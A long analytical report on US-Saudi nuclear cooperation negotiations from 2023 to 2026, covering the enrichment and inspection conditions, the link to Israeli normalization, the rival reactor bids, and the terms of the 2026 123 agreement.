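Saudi leaders wanted Congress involved so that the commitment would last, as the American ambassador in Riyadh said publicly, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Possible U.S.-Saudi Agreements and Normalization with Israel* (2024). The Saudis had watched one president leave the Iran deal, which his predecessor had made without a treaty. The crown prince also concluded that the package was politically possible only under Biden, presumably because a Republican president could not have won over enough Democrats.

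Even Biden might not have won Senate approval for a defense treaty with Saudi Arabia. Senator Christopher Murphy, a Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, objected that the relationship with Riyadh "should not run through Israel". In October 2023, twenty Democratic senators wrote to Biden that a binding defense treaty with the kingdom would need "a high degree of proof" that it served American interests, and that any Saudi nuclear program had to meet the gold standard (Axios, *Senate Dems raise concerns about possible elements of Saudi deal*, 2023). The senators did not threaten to vote no, but 34 votes can defeat a treaty, and those twenty would have needed only fourteen more.

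### Ways around the enrichment ban

The official US position was still strict in April 2023, when Jill Hruby, the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, told senators that Washington was asking the Saudis to meet the same standards as "every other country that we work with". By September, American and Israeli officials were telling the *Wall Street Journal* about a proposed US-run uranium enrichment operation in Saudi Arabia.

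Riyadh had reportedly suggested a version of this under the name "Nuclear Aramco". The name was an odd choice for a plan meant to reassure Washington, because Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, began in the 1930s as an American venture and ended up wholly in Saudi hands. The version the Americans considered was called a "black box" because only Americans would operate the plant and no Saudis could enter. Saudi Arabia asked for the plant to be on land leased to the United States or on an American base, according to press reports collected in FDD's *FAQ* (2024). Critics feared that the kingdom would one day seize the plant.

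The plant would also have taken years to build. Squassoni points out that the United States would probably have had to use American centrifuges, and that Centrus, the American company developing them, was running only a small demonstration in Ohio. She estimates that the European company Urenco took ten years to get its New Mexico plant from licensing to first operation, using proven machines. Even if a Saudi plant had taken half as long, it would not have produced any enriched uranium until about 2030.

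Two other compromises would keep centrifuges out of the kingdom for the time being. In one, Saudi Arabia would forgo enrichment for ten years, after which the two governments would revisit the matter. In the other, it would invest in an enrichment company abroad and receive fuel from it.

In September 2023, a bipartisan group of experts, including Countryman, urged Biden to insist on a binding Saudi promise never to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, in a letter published by FDD (2023). The day before, the crown prince had repeated his vow to match an Iranian bomb, which made it hard to present a Saudi enrichment plant as purely civilian.

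### Einhorn's proposal

Robert Einhorn, a former senior US official who had negotiated civil nuclear agreements, proposed the most detailed compromise in a 2024 essay for Brookings. He agreed that a Saudi renunciation of enrichment would be best but saw no chance of getting one, so his plan combined delay with investment.

For perhaps ten years, Saudi Arabia would not enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, alone or with another country's help, and the United States would not help it do so. A joint body would meet regularly to review the matter, and at the end of that period the two governments would decide together whether to renew or end the moratorium.

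In the meantime the kingdom would get a nuclear industry without centrifuges. American companies would lead construction of its first reactors, large and small, and supply the fuel. The United States would help build a plant to convert Saudi ore concentrate into uranium hexafluoride, the gas fed into centrifuges. The gas was then in short supply worldwide. Saudi investors would also buy a stake in an enrichment business in the United States, possibly with a right to part of its output. Einhorn thought this investment would help Washington too, because Russia supplied about a quarter of the enriched uranium that Americans used, and the $2.72 billion Congress had set aside to expand domestic capacity would not pay for a major new plant. Federal regulators would have to review the foreign stake, but he did not expect them to block it.

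In return, Saudi Arabia would accept the Additional Protocol, give up separating plutonium and send its used fuel abroad. It would also hold no more uranium hexafluoride than it needed for current business. This limit matters because a large stock of the gas would be ready-made feed for a secret enrichment plant.

Einhorn had three reasons for preferring this to an American-run plant in the kingdom. First, Saudi Arabia had no commercial need for a plant, since it had no reactors to fuel and no customers. Second, a plant would set a precedent. South Korea, a treaty ally, had repeatedly asked for advance consent to enrich, and he and other American negotiators had refused. Russia and China might also start offering enrichment plants, with fewer restrictions, to make their reactor bids more attractive. Third, a plant on Saudi soil might lead Congress to revive the failed bill to require a majority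 vote in both chambers.

The moratorium also relied on Saudi motives changing. Einhorn accepted that some in Riyadh wanted enrichment as a route to a bomb, but he hoped that ten years of American protection, and perhaps a change in the threat from Iran, would weaken that wish. His reasoning makes sense if Saudi Arabia was hedging against Iran, because a defense guarantee would address its reason for wanting a bomb, which a ban on centrifuges would leave in place.

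His critics thought even delayed approval would do damage. FDD argued that the prospect of American approval in several years would weaken the case for refusing the UAE, Turkey and Egypt. Countryman, on the same panel as Einhorn, said any term looser than the UAE's would gradually erode American leadership against proliferation, even if it posed no immediate danger. He cited the 2005 nuclear deal with India, which had made his job harder by bending rules Washington had created. He said a bad Saudi agreement would be the "second self inflicted blow", but he had no objection to one on the UAE's terms.

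Countryman also claimed that no country had ever asked Washington for permission to enrich or reprocess for economic reasons. He said countries ask because they want "weapons latency", meaning the option to build weapons later. That claim is too broad, since Japan reprocesses fuel for a large civilian program, but it fits Saudi Arabia much better because the kingdom's commercial case was weak.

A more practical weakness is that Einhorn calls for a joint decision on how the moratorium ends but does not explain what happens if the two governments disagree. If the moratorium then lapses, the United States gets a ten-year delay, and Riyadh will have its reactors and conversion plant by the time it expires. If the moratorium continues until both agree to end it, Washington has a permanent veto, which Riyadh would probably have refused for the same reason that it refused the gold standard. The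 ambiguity might have made the agreement easier to sign in 2024 but led to a dispute when the ten years ended in 2034.

### The rival reactor bids

Saudi Arabia was meanwhile looking for a supplier for its first two large reactors. In May 2022 it invited technical bids from companies in China, Russia, South Korea and France for a site at Khor Duweihin, on the Gulf coast between Qatar and the UAE. It reportedly left out Westinghouse, the American contender. Jane Nakano's *The Saudi Request for U.S. Nuclear Cooperation and Its Geopolitical Quandaries*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the bidders, and most of the following table draws on it.

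| Bidder | In its favor | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| China National Nuclear Corporation | Low price, fastest-growing home industry | Had exported only to Pakistan |
| Rosatom (Russia) | Leading exporter, with projects in Iran and Egypt | The war in Ukraine made a large deal diplomatically risky |
| KEPCO (South Korea) | Built the UAE's reactors, in a similar climate | Short export record |
| EDF (France) | France was first to open nuclear talks with Riyadh, in 2011 | Financial trouble and difficult projects |

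The South Korean bid might still have required US consent because of the American technology in the reactors. An American company would probably have joined as a partner, as in the UAE. China was therefore the most plausible alternative for a buyer that wanted to avoid American conditions.

In August 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Riyadh was considering the Chinese bid. The bid was at least 20% cheaper than the South Korean and French ones, according to a summary by EnterpriseAM (2023), and the kingdom planned to award the contract by the end of the year. China's foreign ministry did not confirm the bid. It promised to keep cooperating with the kingdom on nuclear energy while "strictly abiding by international non-proliferation obligations", Israel Hayom (2023) reported.

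The Saudi officials behind the story said they hoped the bid would push Biden to loosen his conditions, according to *Kingdom Plays China Card* (Dalton, 2023), a summary for the nuclear industry. Telling a newspaper about this aim made the bid a weaker bargaining tactic.

It was also weak for other reasons. Nobody had shown that the Chinese bid included enrichment. FDD thought the bid was unlikely ever to include it, since China was trying to build its own business selling nuclear fuel and had little reason to create a competitor. American protection was the part of the package Riyadh wanted most, and a Chinese reactor contract would have put it at risk. Prince Faisal bin Farhan, the foreign minister, had said in June 2023 that the kingdom would "very much prefer" to have the United States among the bidders.

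The hope that Saudi Arabia would recognize Israel explains the American shift at least as well as the Chinese bid does. Reports of a US-run enrichment plant came less than a month after the story about the bid, which suggests that the bid influenced Washington. But Henderson and Schenker had described the "Nuclear Aramco" idea ten days before that story, and the Saudis had been asking for nuclear help as part of the Israel deal since at least March. Earlier administrations had also faced rival suppliers, and had kept to their terms.

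The competition shaped what the Americans asked for. Einhorn understood that Saudi Arabia had apparently agreed not to cooperate with any other country on nuclear energy while it was working with the United States, and negotiators don't usually ask for exclusivity unless they take the competition seriously. Yet the kingdom did not accept the Chinese offer. It let the 2023 target for a contract pass and extended the deadline for final bids to July 2024. All four foreign companies were still competing that month.

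### The war in Gaza

Talks on the package stopped after Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, and Israel went to war in Gaza. They resumed in January 2024 on different terms. The Palestinian part, vague until then, now required the largest concessions. On February 7 the Saudi government ruled out relations with Israel until Israeli forces left Gaza and a Palestinian state was recognized within the 1967 borders, with East Jerusalem as its capital.

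Netanyahu could not meet that demand. Israelis overwhelmingly opposed concessions to the Palestinians after the attack, and any step toward statehood would have split his coalition. For a time in 2024, Riyadh privately told Washington that a public Israeli commitment to a two-state solution might be enough, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi Arabia abandons pursuit of US defense treaty over Israel stalemate*. As anger over Gaza grew, the crown prince went back to asking for concrete steps toward a state. He also told members of Congress that normalization could endanger his life.

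Washington and Riyadh made much more progress with each other, and by June 2024 they were drafting a defense treaty modeled on the 1960 US-Japan treaty. Under that treaty, each side recognizes that an attack on either in Japanese territory "would be dangerous to its own peace and safety" and promises to respond in line with its constitution. The Congressional Research Service judged that such wording would not oblige the United States to use force to defend Saudi Arabia, but could create an expectation that Washington would do so. In exchange for the treaty, American forces would get lasting but conditional access to the kingdom. A senior Saudi official later described the text as 95% complete.

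Accounts conflict on the nuclear part of the deal. In May 2024, Secretary of State Antony Blinken told a House committee that the administration wanted "gold standard agreements" with any partner. But on July 1, Einhorn reported that, according to his sources, Washington was prepared to build an enrichment plant in the kingdom at some point, and the Saudis would accept the Additional Protocol and some of the stricter monitoring from the Iran deal. Later that month, Biden said he had discussed with Saudi leaders a civilian nuclear facility run by the US and possibly guarded by American troops. But in November, six Saudi and Western officials told Reuters that the nuclear talks had made no progress because Riyadh would not sign an agreement that denied it the right to enrich.

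Both accounts could be partly true. The two governments may have agreed in outline on an American-run enrichment plant while still disagreeing about whether Saudi Arabia had to give up plants of its own. Einhorn's sources may also have been too optimistic, or the officials who spoke to Reuters may have been simplifying. Einhorn's report about the Additional Protocol is secondhand, but if it is right, Riyadh had been holding back its acceptance of wider inspections to trade for an enrichment plant.

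However complete it was, the nuclear agreement could not proceed without Israel. On May 2 a State Department spokesperson described the American and Saudi position as "a package deal" that included a path to two states. Einhorn suggested sending the nuclear agreement to Congress separately, since the war affected it less than the other parts, but he expected the White House to refuse. Time was short because the 90-day review would have to start again when a new Congress took over in January 2025.

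In the autumn the two governments began to separate the parts of the package. The Saudi national security adviser visited the White House in late October to discuss a smaller security agreement without Israel, similar to those the United States had with other Gulf states. By the end of November Saudi Arabia had given up on the full defense treaty. The two sides were still discussing joint exercises, cooperation between arms companies, and perhaps a battalion of Patriot missile defenses, with no US duty to defend the kingdom. Biden left office in January 2025 with the package unfinished and no nuclear agreement signed.

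### Linkage as a bargaining method

There was a serious case for negotiating nuclear cooperation, Saudi recognition of Israel and a US defense treaty together. Riyadh wanted the treaty most, but it had almost no chance in the Senate unless Saudi Arabia recognized Israel. The treaty could also have helped enforce the nuclear terms. Einhorn pointed out that Washington could make the defense guarantee void if the Saudis ever seized an American-run enrichment plant. The threat of losing protection against Iran would probably deter Riyadh more than the threat of losing US reactor fuel.

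Countryman asked why the United States had to "bribe both governments" if Saudi Arabia and Israel both stood to gain from relations. But the Saudi gain was smaller than he implied. Riyadh could already get intelligence and spyware from Israel quietly, and 76% of Saudis in a November 2022 poll had a negative view of the Abraham Accords. Open recognition carried political risk for the crown prince, so he had reason to ask for something in return.

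Tying nuclear cooperation to recognition of Israel made it easier for Washington to justify a concession on enrichment. In the earlier talks, anyone who wanted to soften the American terms had to argue that a weaker agreement was still better for nonproliferation than none. Once Riyadh could offer recognition, Washington could defend a concession by pointing to a diplomatic success, though that success did nothing to make the Saudi program safer. The link also gave Israel, which had many friends in Congress, a reason to accept looser terms. When Countryman was in office, the Israelis kept telling Washington not to let the Saudis have any enrichment. By 2024 Netanyahu was reportedly ready to accept it for the sake of normalization, although the opposition leader Yair Lapid was not.

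Linkage also tied the nuclear agreement to decisions that neither Washington nor Riyadh controlled. Indyk had expected the prospect of Saudi recognition to give Biden leverage over Netanyahu, but after October 2023 it was not worth the collapse of his coalition. The United States and Saudi Arabia could have settled every clause on enrichment and inspections and still had nothing to submit to Congress. (President Trump would return to the demand for recognition in 2026.)

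The failed package left Washington worse off than breaking off the talks would have. Riyadh had not recognized Israel, accepted the Additional Protocol or given up enrichment, but it had learned that an American administration would discuss putting an enrichment plant on Saudi soil. That made it harder for the next US negotiators to insist on a ban.

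## 2025: Washington drops its two conditions

### Wright's opening in Riyadh

Chris Wright, President Trump's new energy secretary, publicly revived the nuclear talks at a press conference in Riyadh on April 13, 2025. He said the difficulty was controlling sensitive technology, and that some ways of doing so would allow "enrichment here in Saudi Arabia", Nereim reported in the *New York Times*. Six years earlier Rick Perry, then Trump's energy secretary, had told Riyadh to forgo enrichment for the whole term of any agreement.

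Wright made it harder for Washington to threaten to walk away by promising early on that there would "certainly be a 123 nuclear agreement", while acknowledging that the two governments had "not reached the details on an agreement", according to the Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia and US to sign civil nuclear energy cooperation agreement* (2025). The two sides had so far agreed only that they would later sign a memorandum on energy, mining and civil nuclear technology. It would carry no financial or legal commitments, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *ICYMI* (2025).

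Reporters also asked whether the talks still depended on Saudi recognition of Israel. Wright replied only that "relationships are always package deals". In early May, two people with knowledge of the talks told Reuters that Washington no longer required recognition before the nuclear talks could advance (*Under Trump, Saudi civil nuclear talks delinked from Israel recognition, sources say*, 2025). One of them said a deal was still not close, because Riyadh would not sign an agreement that ruled out enrichment or reprocessing. Negotiators were again discussing a black box plant, which only Americans could enter.

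Under Biden, Washington would have made a concession on enrichment in exchange for Saudi recognition of Israel. The Trump administration stopped asking for recognition but kept offering the concession.

Trump arrived in Riyadh on May 13. The White House announced that day that Saudi Arabia had promised to invest $600 billion in the United States, but the two countries did not reach a nuclear agreement. Trump had already said the Saudis should "round up" the figure to $1 trillion, and in November they raised it to almost that amount.

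### The defense pact with Pakistan

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. On September 9 Israel struck at Hamas leaders in Doha, the capital of Qatar, which hosts the largest American air base in the region. Eight days later Saudi Arabia signed a mutual defense agreement with Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons. Under its main clause, "any aggression against either country shall be considered an aggression against both". The two governments had been working toward the pact for years, but the attack on Doha gave the Gulf monarchies a new reason to doubt American protection.

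Experts disagree about whether the pact covers Pakistan's nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Pakistan Extends Nuclear Deterrence to Saudi Arabia* (2025) reported, citing officials, that it does. Pakistan's defense minister said his country's capabilities "will be made available according to this agreement", but he later called a nuclear umbrella "not on the radar", according to Chatham House's *Saudi Arabia and Pakistan's mutual defence pact sets a precedent*. Akhtar's *Beyond the Hype*, an analysis for Harvard's Belfer Center, argues that there is no umbrella. The published terms do not mention nuclear weapons, Pakistan keeps its arsenal to deter India, and in 2015 its parliament refused to join the Saudi war in Yemen.

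Akhtar has the better evidence, although a Saudi official left the question open by saying that the pact "encompasses all military means". Brookings' *The signal and substance of the new Saudi-Pakistan defense pact* (2025) suggests that this ambiguity may deter enemies a little. It also treats the pact as a hedge against an unreliable United States.

The pact gave Washington a reason to offer more in the nuclear talks, since it showed that Riyadh was looking elsewhere for protection. But Riyadh was also hinting at access to another country's bomb, which was a reason to refuse it lenient nuclear terms. Brookings expected the Saudis to avoid raising proliferation concerns that might endanger an agreement with the United States. Washington declared the nuclear negotiations complete two months after the pact.

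### What Riyadh received in November

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington on November 18 and 19, his first visit in seven years. Wright and Prince Abdulaziz, the Saudi energy minister, signed a joint declaration that the nuclear negotiations were complete. They signed the 123 agreement itself in July 2026. The White House also announced a Strategic Defense Agreement, future deliveries of F-35 fighters, the sale of nearly 300 tanks, and an AI memorandum promising access to leading American systems. Trump named the kingdom a major non-NATO ally, which gives it easier access to American weapons.

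Saudi Arabia did not recognize Israel in return. The crown prince said "we want to be part of the Abraham Accord", but only with "a clear path of a two-state solution", according to the Arab Center Washington DC's *Washington Policy Weekly*. The table compares the results with the package the Biden administration had discussed. Its entry on other suppliers in 2024 comes from The New Republic, and its entry on inspections is based on what unnamed sources told Robert Einhorn, the former US negotiator.

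| Issue | Package discussed in 2024 | Result in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | Saudi recognition required | No recognition |
| Defense | Treaty modeled on the US-Japan treaty | Agreement without a Senate vote |
| Enrichment | American-run plant under discussion | No public terms |
| Inspections | Additional Protocol, reportedly | "Bilateral safeguard agreements" |
| Other nuclear suppliers | Excluded | US companies as "partners of choice" |

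The defense agreement was much weaker than the treaty Riyadh had wanted. Trump made no promise to seek the 67 Senate votes that a treaty needs, and many experts doubted he could get them, according to the Soufan Center (2025).

The two governments did not publish the full terms of the defense agreement. The White House said the agreement would make it easier for American defense companies to work in the kingdom and bring in Saudi money to offset US costs. The Council on Foreign Relations (2025) adds that the agreement expands American military access. Most of these terms benefit the United States. Hartung (2025), a critic writing in *The Nation*, nevertheless saw the agreement as a "giant step" toward a formal commitment to defend the Saudi government.

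The public evidence suggests otherwise. Al Majalla's *No US-Saudi defence treaty yet, but a good first step*, an article in a Saudi-owned magazine that had reason to praise the visit, acknowledged that the kingdom still lacked a binding mutual-defense commitment. Even Qatar had a more explicit promise, an executive order in which Trump pledged to answer an attack on that country with "all lawful and appropriate measures", including military ones if necessary. The crown prince wanted something permanent because a later president could revoke such an order.

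The nuclear agreement survived without a defense treaty for Riyadh or Saudi recognition of Israel, and its terms remained secret. Wright said on Fox News on November 19 that the deal was "not about enrichment", according to The Algemeiner's *Uranium Enrichment Not Part of Civil Nuclear Deal With Saudi Arabia*. Davenport (2025) pointed out in *U.S., Saudi Arabia Announce Nuclear Cooperation* that Wright may have been referring only to the joint declaration.

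### The report to Congress

Around November 24 the administration sent congressional committees the report that a 2020 law requires for any new 123 agreement with a country that has no Additional Protocol. The filing showed that the administration had dropped its demand for the protocol. The contents became public only on February 19, 2026, when the Arms Control Association and Reuters each described a copy.

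In place of the Additional Protocol, the administration proposed a bilateral safeguards agreement with Saudi Arabia. The agreement would operate "with the involvement" of the IAEA and give the agency the "necessary tools to verify the absence of diversion of nuclear material", according to passages quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Is Trump Jeopardizing Nonproliferation Efforts to Get A Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (2026). This promise is narrower than it sounds, because the IAEA's basic agreement with Saudi Arabia already covers the diversion of declared material but leaves a gap for undeclared work, which the Additional Protocol would fill.

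The extra inspections would also apply only at "locations at which sensitive United States-Saudi civil nuclear cooperation would occur", so they might not cover a facility the Saudis built on their own or with another country.

The one firm condition was that the United States would transfer no nuclear material, equipment or components under the 123 agreement until the bilateral safeguards agreement was in force. Riyadh therefore had to accept some additional inspection before it received any of them.

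The administration did not say in the report that Saudi Arabia could enrich uranium, but it listed enrichment and reprocessing among the "most proliferation sensitive areas of potential nuclear cooperation" that the new safeguards would cover. Kelsey Davenport, the Arms Control Association's director for nonproliferation policy, concluded that the agreement would open the door to Saudi enrichment, "possibly even" with American technology. She allowed that the cooperation might instead be a Saudi investment in a plant in the United States. But a new inspection arrangement for Saudi Arabia would add little to the oversight of a plant on American soil, so the list fits better with a plant in Saudi Arabia. The list is also hard to reconcile with what Wright had told Fox News a few days before.

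The administration attributed the Saudi refusal of the protocol to "sovereignty concerns", in a passage quoted in a letter from lawmakers (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). *Trump Nuclear Deal Could Let Saudis Enrich Fuel, Make Bombs* (Sanger and Broad, 2026) later reported that the Saudis considered the protocol's inspections too intrusive. Yet Riyadh was willing to admit extra inspectors to the sites where it worked with Americans, so its objection was apparently to inspections elsewhere, which matter most for finding a secret plant.

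Davenport also objected that the administration did not explain how the United States would respond if Saudi Arabia misused what it received. She warned that other countries might ask for their own inspection arrangements, which would burden the IAEA, already short of money, and undo years of work to spread the protocol. American negotiators would also find it harder to demand strict terms from Iran. FDD is far more hawkish than the Arms Control Association, but its *Washington Must Not Relax Nonproliferation Standards for Saudi Arabia* (2026) also warned that the deal seemed likely to ease the kingdom's path to a weapon. The IAEA, however, told Gambrell (2026), in *Proposed Saudi-U.S. deal could allow uranium enrichment, arms control experts warn*, that it could verify bilateral agreements if the parties asked.

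Supporters of the deal replied that American involvement would make the Saudi program safer. According to Breakthrough Journal's *What The U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Means for the American Nuclear Industry*, the joint declaration opened the kingdom's "entire nuclear sector" to American nonproliferation standards. The report to Congress does not support a claim that broad, because it ties the extra inspections to sites of US-Saudi cooperation. The supporters' argument works only if the Saudis do all their sensitive nuclear work with Americans, but in November the White House had announced only that American companies would be "partners of choice". Sharon Squassoni called that promise unenforceable in Arms Control Today's *Saudi Arabia's Gilded Nuclear Sweetheart Deal* (2026).

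### Rubio's old position and his department's letter

Marco Rubio, now secretary of state, had been one of the Senate's firmest opponents of such a deal. During the first Trump administration he said the United States "should suspend all talks" until Riyadh accepted the gold standard, and he introduced the 2019 bill with Markey. By the end of November 2025 the second Trump administration had given up on all three conditions in that bill, including a truthful account of Jamal Khashoggi's murder. When asked about the murder during the crown prince's visit, Trump said the prince had known nothing about it.

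On March 18, 2026, Markey and eleven other lawmakers reminded Rubio of his record. They asked him to explain the Saudi "sovereignty concerns", compare the new safeguards with the Additional Protocol, and say whether Washington was considering an enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia. They wanted answers by April 1.

The State Department replied to Markey on May 18. Paul Guaglianone, a senior official in its legislative affairs office, wrote that the pact required a bilateral safeguards agreement and was in "final review" before Trump's signature, according to a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post. He promised a "multi-billion-dollar civil nuclear partnership" and did not mention the gold standard, which the lawmakers had urged. Henry Sokolski, who runs the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center in Washington, objected that if you let a country make nuclear fuel, "you'd better hope they are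 your ...", because reactors operate for decades.

The objections came from both parties. James Risch, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, had said in November that the gold standard "has to be included".

### Why Washington gave way

The administration told Congress in a report that the agreement would place American industry at the heart of the Saudi nuclear program, according to *US removing guardrails from proposed Saudi nuclear deal, document says* (Gardner and Landay, 2026). It also said it wanted to keep strategic competitors out and gain influence in countries that host American reactors. Because the law required a justification, the administration wrote the report to defend a decision the president had already made.

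Government spending supports the commercial explanation. The administration was putting $80 billion into the nuclear sector, including nearly $18 billion in loans to Westinghouse for its AP1000 reactor, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *How US bid prevailed over China, France, Russia in Saudi nuclear deal*. That gave Washington a direct interest in finding Westinghouse customers. Sanger and Broad wrote that Trump allowed for possible enrichment and gave in on inspections to win the first two Saudi reactors for Westinghouse and other American companies.

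It is less clear how much of the work would go to American factories. The vessels and steam generators for the newest US reactors, at Plant Vogtle in Georgia, came from South Korea and the pressurizers from Italy, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026). The main enrichment plant operating in the United States belongs to Urenco and uses European centrifuges.

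The Foreign Policy Research Institute concludes that if Riyadh wants enrichment soon, it will more likely turn to Russia or China. Menton argues more persuasively that neither country has shown much interest in giving its customers enrichment technology, although both are eager to sell reactors. Competition was therefore a weak reason for Washington to concede enrichment, even though it was a good reason to want the reactor contract.

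Business and competition also don't explain why the change came in 2025. Chinese and Russian companies had been in the Saudi bidding since 2022, and the first Trump administration was already keen to sell reactors when Perry insisted on both conditions. One new factor was Trump's order that officials complete 20 new 123 agreements by the end of his term. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's top arms control official, told Congress that he had negotiated five, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Democratic lawmakers express concerns over Saudi Arabia 123 agreement* (2026). The administration cited the goal of 20 deals in its report on Saudi Arabia and condemned the "failed policies of inaction and indecision" of the past. The target's effect on the Saudi terms is an inference, but a plausible one, because a quota rewards officials for signing agreements and gives them little reason to hold out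 for better terms.

Saudi investment may have been another motive, though neither government has said that the money bought easier nuclear terms. Saudi Arabia raised its investment pledge from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion during the November visit that produced the nuclear declaration, and the White House celebrated both in one announcement. Actual investment may fall well short of the pledge, which is close to the Saudi economy's annual output.

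The president's family also had business interests in Saudi Arabia. Reuters reported that the kingdom had invested $2 billion in a firm formed by Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law, and that Trump towers were planned in Jeddah and Riyadh. One critic quoted by Common Dreams called the nuclear deal "corruption at the expense of US national security". The public evidence does not show that these business ties changed the nuclear terms.

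The June 2025 strikes on Iran are the weakest explanation for why Washington dropped its conditions. Wright had accepted the possibility of Saudi enrichment two months before the strikes, and Washington had dropped the link to Israel by early May. The strikes might have influenced the later decision on inspections, perhaps by making Washington more anxious to reassure Riyadh, but no official has said so. The Saudis had also complained for years that Washington tolerated enrichment in Iran. Bombing Iran's enrichment plants weakened that complaint and gave the United States a better argument for refusing to allow Saudi enrichment.

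The wider war with Iran in 2026 did not change the American position either. Between February and May, Iran and groups it backs carried out more than 1,200 attacks on Saudi energy and government sites, according to researchers cited by the Congressional Research Service. An enrichment plant in the kingdom would have been an obvious target. Yet the safeguards Guaglianone described in May were the same kind the administration had proposed in November.

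Trump's own priorities were probably the deciding factor, though this too is an inference. He wanted large deals with Riyadh, and he could conclude the nuclear agreement without the votes of 67 senators or any concession from Israel. Riyadh had refused the two conditions since 2012 and showed no sign of accepting them. If Trump wanted an agreement signed during his term, dropping them was the easiest concession to make.

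## July 2026: what the agreement says about enrichment and suppliers

President Trump approved the nuclear agreement on July 16, 2026, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *Presidential Determination on the Proposed Agreement for Cooperation* (2026). Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed it on July 20, and Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman signed for Saudi Arabia on July 22. The agreement lasts 30 years. The administration sent it to Congress on August 24, and the text appeared as House Document 119-191. Two side letters on carrying out the agreement remain confidential, as does the classified version of the State Department's proliferation assessment.

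Much of the agreement is standard, but its clauses on enrichment and suppliers are more unusual. According to FDD's *Saudi Nuclear Deal Raises Concern Over Diluted U.S. Nonproliferation Standards* (2026), it lets American companies export reactors, equipment, information about the fuel cycle, and low-enriched uranium that stays under inspection. Saudi Arabia may not put any of this to military use or pass it to another country without US consent. The Atomic Energy Act requires conditions of this kind in every 123 agreement.

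### The path to enrichment

The main enrichment clause covers uranium that the United States supplies under the agreement or that Saudi Arabia produces with equipment supplied under it. This uranium "may be enriched if the parties agree in writing" after they complete a Joint Enrichment and Conversion Study (Arms Control Association, 2026). The clause does not cover Saudi uranium enriched in a plant without American technology. The UAE agreed to forgo even such plants, but Saudi Arabia did not.

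The two-year study is to start as soon as the agreement takes effect. Officials designated by the two governments will assess the "long-term commercial feasibility" of enrichment in both countries and identify technologies that Americans could develop in the United States and later deploy in Saudi Arabia. When the agreement was signed, PBS's *Critics warn U.S. nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia could fuel proliferation* described the test for an enrichment plant as commercial viability. The text is somewhat stricter, because the study must also consider proliferation risks and the IAEA's ability to inspect such a plant.

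It is unclear how much weight those risks will carry. Before the text came out, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, asked how the study would weigh them and how the two governments would reach a final decision. Either government can refuse, since both must agree in writing. But the Arms Control Association still wants to know who will conduct the study and whether they will have conflicts of interest.

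A favorable study would lead to more negotiations. The governments would consult on transferring sensitive technology and on the legal steps each must take at home, then "develop arrangements and procedures" for enrichment. American law requires a separate agreement to transfer enrichment technology, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *What a US-Saudi Arabia Nuclear Agreement Could Mean*, a collection of answers by Columbia University scholars.

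Squassoni (2026), in *The US-Saudi nuclear deal isn't dead*, identifies another legal obstacle in Section 101 of the Arms Export Control Act, which penalizes a country that receives enrichment equipment unless the plant is under multilateral "auspices and management". An American-run plant would hardly have multilateral management, though the administration might argue that IAEA inspections make the arrangement multilateral. The penalty would probably not deter Riyadh. Squassoni estimates that the kingdom, which pays the United States $4 billion to $5 billion a year for military equipment, would lose about $5 million in economic aid under a similar rule on reprocessing technology.

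A Saudi plant using American technology could enrich uranium to 5%, which takes about seven-tenths of the work needed to produce weapons-grade uranium. It could enrich up to 20%, which takes about nine-tenths of that work, only after the two governments complete another study, this one on high-assay low-enriched uranium, a fuel for some advanced and small reactors.

The higher limit is hard to justify by Saudi Arabia's plans, because the first two reactors it wants to buy are large ones that would run on fuel enriched to about 5%. A scholar at the Center on Global Energy Policy calls enrichment to 19.9% dangerous. If Saudi Arabia diverted such material from a declared plant, a hidden plant could enrich it to weapons grade very quickly. Menton points out that the joint study could consider enrichment levels much higher than the 2015 nuclear deal allowed Iran.

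A limit on the enrichment percentage also does not limit a plant's capacity. According to Squassoni, the only American-designed centrifuges now operating in the United States, the AC-100M, each provide about 350 separative work units (SWU) a year. The Iranian machines that most concern US officials provide 8 to 10. The IAEA's yardstick for one bomb is 25 kg of uranium-235, or about 28 kg of uranium at 90%, which takes roughly 5,400 SWU to make from natural uranium. About 15 of the American machines or 600 of the Iranian ones could do that much work in a year. In practice 15 would be too few, because a plant needs enough machines in sequence to reach 90%, but a small number of American centrifuges could still do the work of a large Iranian plant.

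### What Washington did not promise

The agreement does not oblige the United States to supply enrichment technology. It also does not authorize the transfer of restricted data, a legal category of secret nuclear information that, in Menton's reading, presumably includes enrichment technology. Any development or demonstration of technology in connection with the study must take place in the United States. The agreement does not give Saudi Arabia advance consent to enrich, which some critics had feared it would.

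A scholar at the Center on Global Energy Policy thinks the two governments are unlikely to complete all these steps before Trump leaves office. The dates support that view, since even if the agreement had taken effect at the start of December 2026, a two-year study would have ended in December 2028, the month before the next president takes over. Nuclear cooperation also cannot begin until the IAEA's board approves the new inspection arrangement. Another scholar at the center concludes that the United States has "an effective veto" over both enrichment and reprocessing, and that Saudi Arabia will enrich uranium only if a later administration allows it.

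If Saudi Arabia broke the agreement, the United States could enforce its veto by ending cooperation and demanding the return of what it had supplied. The center's scholars disagree about how well this would work. One calls it unrealistic to expect a violator to hand back technology, and doubts that anyone could dismantle a reactor or remove its used fuel without the owner's help. Another thinks the concerns are manageable, because Washington could also impose sanctions under other laws and the IAEA could report Saudi Arabia to the UN Security Council.

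The ban on passing technology to other countries depends partly on Saudi officials enforcing it at home. According to the Center on Global Energy Policy, Saudi Arabia has reportedly broken similar promises by transferring American conventional weapons without US approval. In its assessment of the nuclear agreement, the State Department acknowledges that the kingdom "currently lacks comprehensive export control and dual-use regulations".

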